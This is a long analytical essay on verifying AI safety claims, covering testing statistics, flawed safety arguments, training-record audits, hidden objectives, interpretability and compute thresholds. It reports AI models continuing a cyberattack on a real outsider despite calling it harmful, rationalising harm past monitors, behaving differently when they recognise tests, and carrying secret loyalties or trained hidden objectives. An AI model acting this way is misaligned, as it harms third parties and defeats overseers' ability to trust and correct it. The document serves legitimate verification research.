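Rudner thought science could be objective, but only if scientists were precise about the value judgements they make. A verification standard can make these judgements precise by fixing the grading rules and the confidence level before the tests begin, and by requiring stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. Larkfield might need only modest evidence that its assistant books the right restaurant table, but very strong evidence that it will not help with a virus.

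### What clean tests can show

A run of tests without a single failure supports a definite limit on the failure rate. Suppose an assistant fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent and typical of real use. Its chance of getting through *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

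Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials at about 3/*n*. Larkfield's 5,000 clean tasks would therefore rule out rates above 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. At 200 million tasks a day, that still allows up to 120,000 harmful steps daily.

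The table shows how many clean trials it takes to rule out lower rates, and how long those trials would take if each lasted an hour and 1,000 machines ran them in parallel.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| One in a million | 3 million | About 4 months |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | About 340 years |

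A single failure in *n* trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need over 50% more trials to establish the same limit. With no failures, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many trials, because the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 7/*n*, whereas every tenfold cut in the failure rate requires ten times as many.

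In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether anyone could show that a computer program met a limit as strict as aviation's one catastrophic fault in a billion hours. They concluded that testing could not show this, and that other evidence, such as a good record with similar programs or a careful development process, could strengthen the case, but not by nearly enough. They were wary of building systems whose safety depends on a level of reliability that nobody can confirm.

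Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA agreed about testing, and also considered a popular workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and engineers run all the versions together, choosing the output by vote. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, three versions would fail together only once in a billion hours. But experiments had found that separate programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing whether failures are independent is also infeasible for systems this reliable.

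Aviation regulators require a more rigorous software development process as the possible harm from a fault increases, rather than a measured failure rate. Rudner's argument supports much the same approach. However, the aviation approach was developed for programs that engineers can read, unlike a neural network's weights.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Since nobody can run three billion realistic trials, a developer that claims a very low risk must rely on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report putting the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

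P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The bar means "given that". Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, there is a 1% chance that its argument is unsound, and the catastrophe would have a 0.1% chance of happening if so. The total is

P(*X*) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the authors refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

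Physicists' assurances about particle colliders illustrate the problem. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that any upper bound on the total risk must mostly reflect the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, and nobody has 10⁴⁰ sound assessments to show that flaws are that rare.

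Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on getting them right. An influential safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven, needed around 30 steps to reach a risk of less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

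That analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Nobody corrected this until the collider had been running for five years. The corrected risk estimate was even lower, so the flaw had done no harm, but the people running the collider could not have known that in advance.

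The experts who designed Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, worked in a mature science and knew the work was dangerous. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

The least certain number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. It may be tiny for a collider, since nobody has a convincing account of how one could destroy the Earth. But 0.1% may be too low for AI. If Larkfield argues that no user can get past its filters and is wrong, the people who get past them will have a working assistant and will already be trying to misuse it.

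A developer might object that the true risk could also be lower than the estimate. That is a fair reply to an estimate of 30%, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves far more room for the true risk to be higher than lower. A developer might also object that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because no argument for the pencil's safety is infallible. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

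Developers can reduce the risk from a mistaken argument by adding others that do not depend on it. One safety study for the Geneva collider gave three arguments. The first was that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have already produced equally dangerous ones. If that was wrong too, any black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

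Suppose Larkfield has three such arguments about misuse, and each has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in 1,000. If the arguments share a hidden assumption, for example that the assistant's written reasoning shows what it is really doing, the chance could be close to 10%. A verifier should therefore look for what the arguments have in common before counting them.

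### Why AI tests fall short of the rule

The rule of three assumes that test tasks resemble real ones. Suppose one task in 100,000 puts Larkfield's assistant in an unusual situation where it nearly always does harm. A sample of 5,000 tasks has about a 95% chance of including none of these, yet users would encounter the situation some 2,000 times a day. People who want to misuse the assistant add to the risk because they do not choose tasks at random. Once someone finds a request that defeats its safeguards, a failure that would occur once in a billion ordinary tasks can occur every time that person makes the request.

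Developers also tend to retrain and retest until the results look good. Suppose every version of Larkfield's assistant fails 1% of the time. Each version has a 37% chance of passing 100 test tasks without a failure, so if Larkfield tries five, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will pass. That version would have a clean record but be no safer than the others. Larkfield could avoid this problem by retesting the chosen version on new tasks.

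The assumption of independence fails partly because every copy of an assistant has the same weights. When one human driver misreads a new road sign, most others still read it correctly, but a sign that confuses one copy of a driving system will probably confuse them all. If a fault appears only when a popular website changes its layout, Larkfield could run 30 million clean tasks the day before the change and learn nothing about the fault, because all of those tasks would use the old layout and so amount to only one trial of it. A low average rate of harm might then consist of years without an accident followed by many accidents in one afternoon.

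The rule also works only if the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during those tests. However often regulators repeated the official test, they would not have learned what the cars emitted on the road. Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also exploited loopholes in evaluations more often, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment.

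### What models said and what they did

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good grounds for distrusting tests of a model's dispositions that ask it what it would be wrong to do. It is the technical report accompanying *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI (2026) published in October 2026 about the July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by someone unconnected with the exercise.

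During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary that serves as its memory. The researchers stopped a replay of the incident just before an important step in the attack and edited this summary. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools that could not affect anybody, or asked it directly about the situation.

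After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers found the same gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models in the main comparison. The size of the gap depends somewhat on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, not whether the attack would cause harm, the gap was clear in just three models. Even so, a verifier who relied on the models' answers would have judged several of them much safer than they were.

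Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of reasoning for this conclusion that they considered clearly invalid. In 12% of its answers, for instance, the model treated a 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had deployed it in June 2026. Every invalid justification they found supported the same conclusion, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever reasoning allowed the model to complete its task, but they lack the information about its training needed to confirm this.

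This kind of reasoning can defeat both a model's good judgement and the monitoring software that companies use to read the model's reasoning and flag signs of bad intentions. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident inside the company, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A developer that counted the two safeguards as independent would have overestimated how safe they were together.

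The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and ran eight models through each one two to five times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
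| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so GPT-5.5 might attack if the task were easier or if OpenAI made it more capable.

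Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, so the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1%. But those runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises, and a model may well behave similarly each time it repeats an exercise. If it always did, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the limit would be 3%. Both limits apply only to exercises like these, for which the researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

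Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it suspected that it was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, considered this far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were involved. A model that suspects a test can thus look better or worse than it is, depending on what it thinks the test is for.

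A company may be wrong to dismiss a bad result because the model said its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions in its simulated replay only after saying this, and was cautious about applying the results to the real world. But Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when its target was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

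Models sometimes think they are in a simulation during ordinary work too. OpenAI reported that this happened in 0.76% of the internal use it examined. At that rate, Larkfield's assistant would think so in about 1.5 million tasks a day. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says nothing around it is real.

### Are safety tests circular?

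Häggström argues that test results are useful only if the model is not deceiving the testers. Testers must therefore already know that it lacks either the ability or the inclination to deceive them, which is one of the things they are trying to find out. He calls the procedure "largely circular, and therefore, strictly speaking, useless".

The argument does not apply to bad results, because attacking a stranger's software in front of testers would not help a model appear safe. Testers therefore learn something important when a model does it. Without tests, nobody would have known that Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

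Good test results can also be evidence of safety without being conclusive. Suppose there is a 30% chance before testing that a model has a harmful disposition, and that a model without one passes the tests 99% of the time. The table shows the chance that a model that passes has the disposition.

| Chance that a harmful model passes | Chance that the model is harmful, given that it passed |
|---|---|
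| 5% | 2% |
| 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 30% |

Häggström's conclusion is correct in the last row, where a harmful model passes as often as a harmless one, so the result is not evidence either way. In the middle row, a harmful model recognises many of the tests but shows harmful behaviour in others. Passing is then weak evidence of safety, and failing would raise the chance that the model is harmful from 30% to about 94%. The testers need some reason to think that a dishonest model would have done worse, but they don't have to assume that the model is honest.

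Repeating the tests is of limited help if some harmful models can recognise them. Suppose one in five harmful models can recognise every test that anyone knows how to build, while the others eventually get caught. The chance that the model is harmful will then never fall below about 8%, however many tests it passes. As with the flawed safety argument, the conclusion rests on an assumption that may be wrong, in this case that the model cannot recognise the tests. An 8% chance of harmfulness might be tolerable in an assistant that can only suggest recipes, but not in one that could help to cause a catastrophe.

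Häggström is right that tests cannot support a claim of very low risk for a model that may be able to deceive its testers, but wrong that they are useless. Developers can partly get around this problem with evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. They can train a harmful habit into a model and see whether testers who have not been told about it can find it. They can also use training records and studies of a model's internal workings, though both have limits. For now, a test can still be nearly uninformative if the model recognizes it as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

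Häggström also objects that a developer cannot test a system before deploying it, because the testers are themselves using it. If a model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be the first it could manipulate. The July incident shows that testing can also put outsiders at risk. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests but no longer is. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders from a model's actions, but the model could still manipulate the testers, who have to read what it writes.

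## Checking how a model was trained

A model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, but it cannot change the data it has already learned from. Inspecting the training therefore gives a verifier evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. It can also reveal that a developer misdescribed its work, or that an intruder tampered with the training without the developer noticing.

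Whether a developer owes the public such an inspection depends on what it claims. If Larkfield claims that its assistant can write working code, a test can check that without anyone seeing the training data. A test is not enough to show that the assistant has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. People a developer puts at risk can reasonably ask for evidence that would look different if the developer's claim were false, and for some claims the finished model's behaviour does not provide it.

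### Records of computing power and training runs

The amount of computing power used is the easiest thing to measure about a training run. But according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has had an independent technical way to check them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to do it. The title refers to a language model, and the scheme was meant to let a government confirm what a company had trained without seeing the company's secrets:

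1. Specialised AI chips save a copy of the weights in their memory at random moments, and store a hash of each copy where the company cannot alter it.
2. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data in order, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of the company's chips, read the hashes and look for signs of physical tampering.
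4. For each hash, the company produces the transcript that led to those weights. On computers that both sides trust, the verifier re-runs a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results nearly match. They never match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.
5. Governments keep a register of who owns each chip, starting at the factory, so that nobody can train a model on chips the inspectors do not know about.

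Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of a company's chips. If a fraction *q* of the chips hold evidence of a forbidden training run, the chance that *s* random inspections miss all of them is (1 − *q*)ˢ. When *q* is 1%, about 230 inspections give a 90% chance of finding at least one, whether the company owns a hundred thousand chips or ten million. Shavit estimated that catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, in a world with ten million AI chips, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do that, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they leave traces on fewer chips.

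The fourth step is the weak one, because a dishonest company might invent a transcript that leads to the same weights, or describe one long run as several short ones. Shavit suggested making companies commit to their training data before they start, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will save. But he did not see how to extend this to reinforcement learning in which the model's own attempts supply the data during training. This gap is serious because developers use reinforcement learning to shape much of the behaviour a verifier cares about. The scheme also leaves out small training runs, including modest extra training of an existing model.

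A more direct approach is hardware attestation. A chip holds a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read, and uses it to sign a statement of which program it ran on which data. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, think such statements could cover the computing power, data and techniques used to build a model without revealing the details. They list physical tampering and leaks of trade secrets among the unsolved problems.

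Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how soon anyone could use them. Cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, are usable now. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic is also usable now. It has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative customers, but nobody has tested it systematically on customers who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread, so even a project begun when he published in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034.

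Training records are also of little use if users get a different model. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers, found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving. This may be among the easier gaps to close. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates hardware that attests which model produced an answer as a near-term prospect, because cloud companies already sell the underlying technology and mainly need to build it into their AI products.

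A verifier who relies on attestation has to trust whoever signed the training records, because nobody can recompute a large model and compare the two copies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* warns that an attacker who takes over the signing system can get a valid signature for a corrupted training run.

Verifiers could check how a model was trained by combining several kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together. For rules between states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

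| Layer | What it gives the verifier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Researchers have often broken similar features, and insecure chips may need replacing. |
| Network taps | The data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware. |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Engineers have not solved several technical problems. |
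| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Everyone who knows of a violation may be loyal. |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well. |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages and informants' reports | Other parties cannot easily check it. |

It will probably be possible to evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had put through a demanding certification. The layers that rely on people need no new technology.

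Checking how a model was trained is hardest between rival governments. A regulator checking a company in its own country can demand documents, punish false statements and protect employees who speak up. Larkfield could already give such a regulator signed logs, its cloud bills and private interviews with the engineers who ran the training. Faking all of these consistently would take a fairly large conspiracy. But even complete records would not show that the assistant is safe, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats choosing rules that achieve their purpose as a separate problem.

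### Secret loyalties

Suppose Larkfield's assistant favours hotels owned by one of Larkfield's investors. Users who are told about the bias can allow for it or go elsewhere, but if nobody discloses it, the assistant has a secret loyalty. A 2026 position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, uses this term when a model is disposed to advance a particular party's interests and nobody has told operators, auditors or users. The party might be a foreign state or an executive at the company. The paper mentions one deployed model that systematically consulted a certain individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

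In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that developers and governments neglect this danger. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping a service running) and integrity (keeping a system free of secret or unauthorised changes). AI companies protect availability because they lose revenue when their service goes down, and the theft of model weights, a breach of confidentiality, is getting more attention. Integrity gets much less attention, although a corrupted model could mislead every office that relies on it. In one survey, 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

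Banerjee and Aarne thought models still lacked the awareness and skill to scheme on someone's behalf in varied situations, but might soon gain both. Models seem to be gaining at least the awareness, since GPT-6 Astra usually noticed that its tool results in the simulated cyber exercises were fabricated.

A secret loyalty undermines even the consent of willing users, because someone who accepts that an assistant makes mistakes has not agreed to let it work for somebody else. The developer's assurance is also weak evidence. The developer may not know that an intruder or employee has tampered with the model, and the culprit may be someone in charge. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access.

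A verifier can ask where each part of the training data came from, who changed it, and which model wrote any artificial examples. She can plant known bad examples to see whether the company's filters catch them. She can also compare the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version, and confirm that no single employee could have replaced it. These checks are better at showing that nobody altered a file after approval than at showing that the data was sound to begin with. Training sets contain trillions of word fragments, and even very accurate filters miss some tampering. A record of every training step would take an impractical amount of storage.

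Inspecting the training data is still worthwhile. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that it can reveal a secret loyalty that outside tests miss. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the available defences underdeveloped, so they would also monitor models in use and limit what the models can do unsupervised.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tried out an audit on a model its researchers had deliberately given a flaw, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. During training, developers often use a "reward model", a second model that imitates human judges and scores the first one's answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these errors, then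 rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

The model also exploited the other five errors, and new ones that it read about later. It had apparently learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the flaw then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Combined working time | Found the objective? |
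|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data and interpretability tools | 1.5 hours | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data and interpretability tools | 31 hours | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 10 hours | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Over 70 hours | No |

Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as a success for interpretability tools. The tools did help Team 1 finish very quickly, but Team 3 had to work without them and in practice never used the weights either. It questioned the model and searched the training data for suspicious names and phrases. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search for passages with a similar meaning would have turned up the documents that gave Team 1 its answer. The interpretability tools also worked in some cases where such searches failed, so they may add something. But all three successful teams had access to the training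 data, and Team 4 did not.

The training data helped because it ruled out wrong explanations. Team 4 noticed many odd behaviours but could not tell whether someone had trained the model to produce each one. The training examples would have ruled out many of those explanations.

The exercise had only four teams, which differed in size and experience. Even if the three successes are treated as independent, a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed three times out of three in 5% of such exercises. The task may also have been unusually easy for teams with the data, because about one in 10,000 of the documents they received contained the crucial information explicitly. If a bad disposition grew out of many small influences, there would be no such document to find. Every team received a flawed model, so the exercise does not show how often auditors would wrongly flag a sound one.

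With those reservations, the result casts doubt on current practice, because Team 4's access was meant to resemble an outside auditor's. If a developer only lets a verifier talk to its model, and then announces that she found no hidden objective, the public has learned little. To judge such a claim, a verifier should at least be able to search the training data.

### What a formal proof can guarantee

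Suppose Larkfield routes its assistant's payments through a small program that must never send more than $500 a day unless the user confirms. An engineer can write this rule as a logical statement and use proof-checking software to confirm that it follows from the program's code. Unlike any number of passed tests, the proof covers every request the assistant could make, including attempts to get around the rule.

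However, the guarantee holds only if the computer runs the code correctly and the engineer described the situation correctly. If the assistant can also buy things with a stored credit card, more than $500 may leave the account even though the proof is still valid. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a 2026 paper about how to authorise the use of AI, makes the same general point, that formal checks are decisive only within the system somebody has specified.

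Harm is extremely hard to specify. An assistant proven never to delete a file could still replace the file's contents with blanks. To prove that it never hurts anybody, an engineer would need to define harm in terms of the text and commands it produces. But the same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and whether it causes harm depends on what the reader does with it. Better proof software would not solve this, because the difficulty is in stating what to prove. Formal proof is therefore much more useful for the simple guards around a model than for the model's own judgement.

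Claims about training are easier to state exactly. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. Another system proves that a decision tree, a far simpler kind of model, was trained under a fairness rule. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still take too much computation and are too awkward for routine use on large models.

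### Must anyone understand the model?

If behaviour cannot show that a model lacks hidden objectives and no proof is available, one might require developers to explain how their models work internally. Seth and Sankarapu come close to this position. They accept that tests are often good enough for claims about bias or narrow abilities, but they consider evidence from the model's internals necessary for claims about the absence of hidden objectives or deception.

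Their argument, like Häggström's charge that safety tests are circular, is strongest against a model that conceals its objective perfectly. They also conclude too quickly that if studying behaviour is not enough, we have to look inside the model, since Team 3 found what it needed in the training data.

Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes, simple programs that read a network's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such probes would be valuable in an audit, where experts can study each alarm, but less valuable as a permanent monitor. If one in 10,000 of the assistant's 200 million daily tasks involved deception, a probe this accurate would catch at least 19,000 cases a day but also raise about two million false alarms.

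Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial because they do not think interpretability is mature enough for a legal requirement. A developer would support a specific claim about a model with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment showing which components produce the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the tests on sealed hardware and publish the result, whatever it was. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of the trial could work today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full trial is not yet feasible on models with 405 billion or more. They also take seriously the objection that a reproducible signal inside a model may have little to do with what the model does, in which case regulators would replace one false assurance with another. If the trial fails, they think governments should demand narrower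 claims.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* takes the other side. A hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of her brain because she has passed training, examinations and supervised practice, and because others can monitor her results, sue her or end her career. The paper calls for similar arrangements for each use of an AI system, with authorisation refused if any essential part, such as monitoring or a procedure for withdrawal, is missing. *Bounding the Black Box* supports this side with a method for calculating an upper limit on a system's failure rate without access to its internals. The limit may not hold in real use if the tests do not resemble it.

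The comparison with surgeons is a good one, but it supports more inspection than it first seems to. A medical board cannot see into a surgeon's mind, so it checks where she trained and who supervised her, much as a verifier checks training records. The board also has two advantages over an AI regulator. Patients have a fair idea of what human surgeons want, and a bad surgeon harms people one at a time, so the board can often stop her after the first few. Larkfield's assistant could do harm everywhere at once, so withdrawing permission afterwards would be too late.

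The monitoring the argument relies on is also patchy. According to the paper itself, only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI medical devices came with a forward-looking study of how they performed after going on sale.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* also cites a clinical study in which researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal activity more reliably than the model acted on them, with a gap of 53 percentage points. The paper takes this as a sign that understanding a model does not give anyone control over it. That inference is fair, but the gap also suggests that a model's internals can contain information its answers leave out, which is why Seth and Sankarapu want to examine the internals.

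The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and calls it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Seth and Sankarapu concede that inspection alone cannot yet settle whether a model has such objectives. Both positions are compatible with requiring developers to let a verifier inspect a model's internals when they claim that a potentially catastrophic system has no hidden objectives, though neither supports requiring developers to fully understand a model before deploying it. If the verifier cannot make sense of what she finds, the developer should stop making that claim and rely on restrictions that would hold even if the claim were false. Tests, monitoring and the power to withdraw the system are probably enough for an assistant that only books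 meetings.

### Trade secrets and security

Larkfield has some good reasons not to hand everything over. Its data and training methods may have been very expensive to develop, and a rival would want to see them. The data may include private conversations. Giving an auditor a copy of the weights creates another copy that could be stolen. Seth and Sankarapu add that techniques for finding the parts of a model that make it refuse dangerous requests could also help someone disable those parts. Inspectors with wide powers could abuse them by spying on companies or favouring some over others.

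Trade secrets are the weakest of these reasons. Tax inspectors and financial auditors routinely see confidential records and must keep them secret. Shavit also notes that a company's refusal to cooperate with an audit would itself suggest guilt. Trade secrets can justify conditions on access, but it is hard to see why they should outweigh the safety of people who gain nothing from the secrecy.

Security deserves more weight, because a leak of a dangerous model would harm the public the inspection was meant to protect. A verifier can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, or on isolated computers that both sides trust and that release only the verdict. AISI has tried confidential safety tests of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says skilled attackers could probably still break into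 current hardware, so guards and locked doors may protect the most dangerous models better than chip-based security.

Team 3's success also suggests that a verifier can often do without the riskiest item. Larkfield could keep the weights on its own machines and let her question the assistant and search the training data there, with names and private details masked. If she needs to study the internals, she could send her analysis to run on those machines and receive only the results. The arrangement must also be affordable. Shavit thought developers would accept an extra 1% on their computing bill much more readily than an extra 20%, and even 1% would matter more to a ten-person company than to Larkfield.

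If Larkfield still allows only conversations with the assistant, the verifier should report that she found no hidden objective in those conversations, not that none exists.

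## Tying the duty to capability, computing power and reach

It is reasonable to require Larkfield to open its training data to a verifier before 200 million people let its assistant operate their computers. It would be excessive to require the same of a supermarket whose chatbot suggests recipes, since that chatbot is unlikely to cause serious harm.

Lawyers call this idea proportionality, meaning that a burden should be no heavier than its purpose requires. When less can go wrong, people have a weaker complaint against an unchecked system, but requiring checks would still make its users wait. Qualified checkers are also scarce. The outside review of DeepMind's argument about Gemini took nearly 80 working days. If every chatbot got that much attention, checkers would have little time left for systems that might kill somebody.

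A law needs a trigger, a measurable feature that brings a system under a stricter standard. Under EU rules, for instance, an ordinary car licence has long covered vans of up to 3.5 tonnes, and drivers of heavier vehicles need another test. Weight works fairly well because heavy vehicles do more damage in a crash, anyone can weigh a vehicle before it reaches the road, and nobody can make a ten-tonne lorry weigh three tonnes. It is still imperfect, because manufacturers design many vans to have a maximum weight of exactly 3.5 tonnes. A good trigger for AI would rise with the possible harm, be measurable before the harm happens, and be hard for a developer to change without also changing the danger.

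### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals for international rules start from it. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin. The chips are also physical objects from a small number of suppliers, which makes them easier to track than ideas. The paper describes a compute threshold as an "initial filter", which picks out models that deserve a closer look but doesn't show that they are dangerous.

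Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the figure is unchanged in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the amendment postponed many duties for other high-risk AI systems but not for these models.

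California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set the same threshold.

| Law | Training compute | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Not a condition |
| California's SB 53, as passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
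| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More duties at two levels of revenue and spending |

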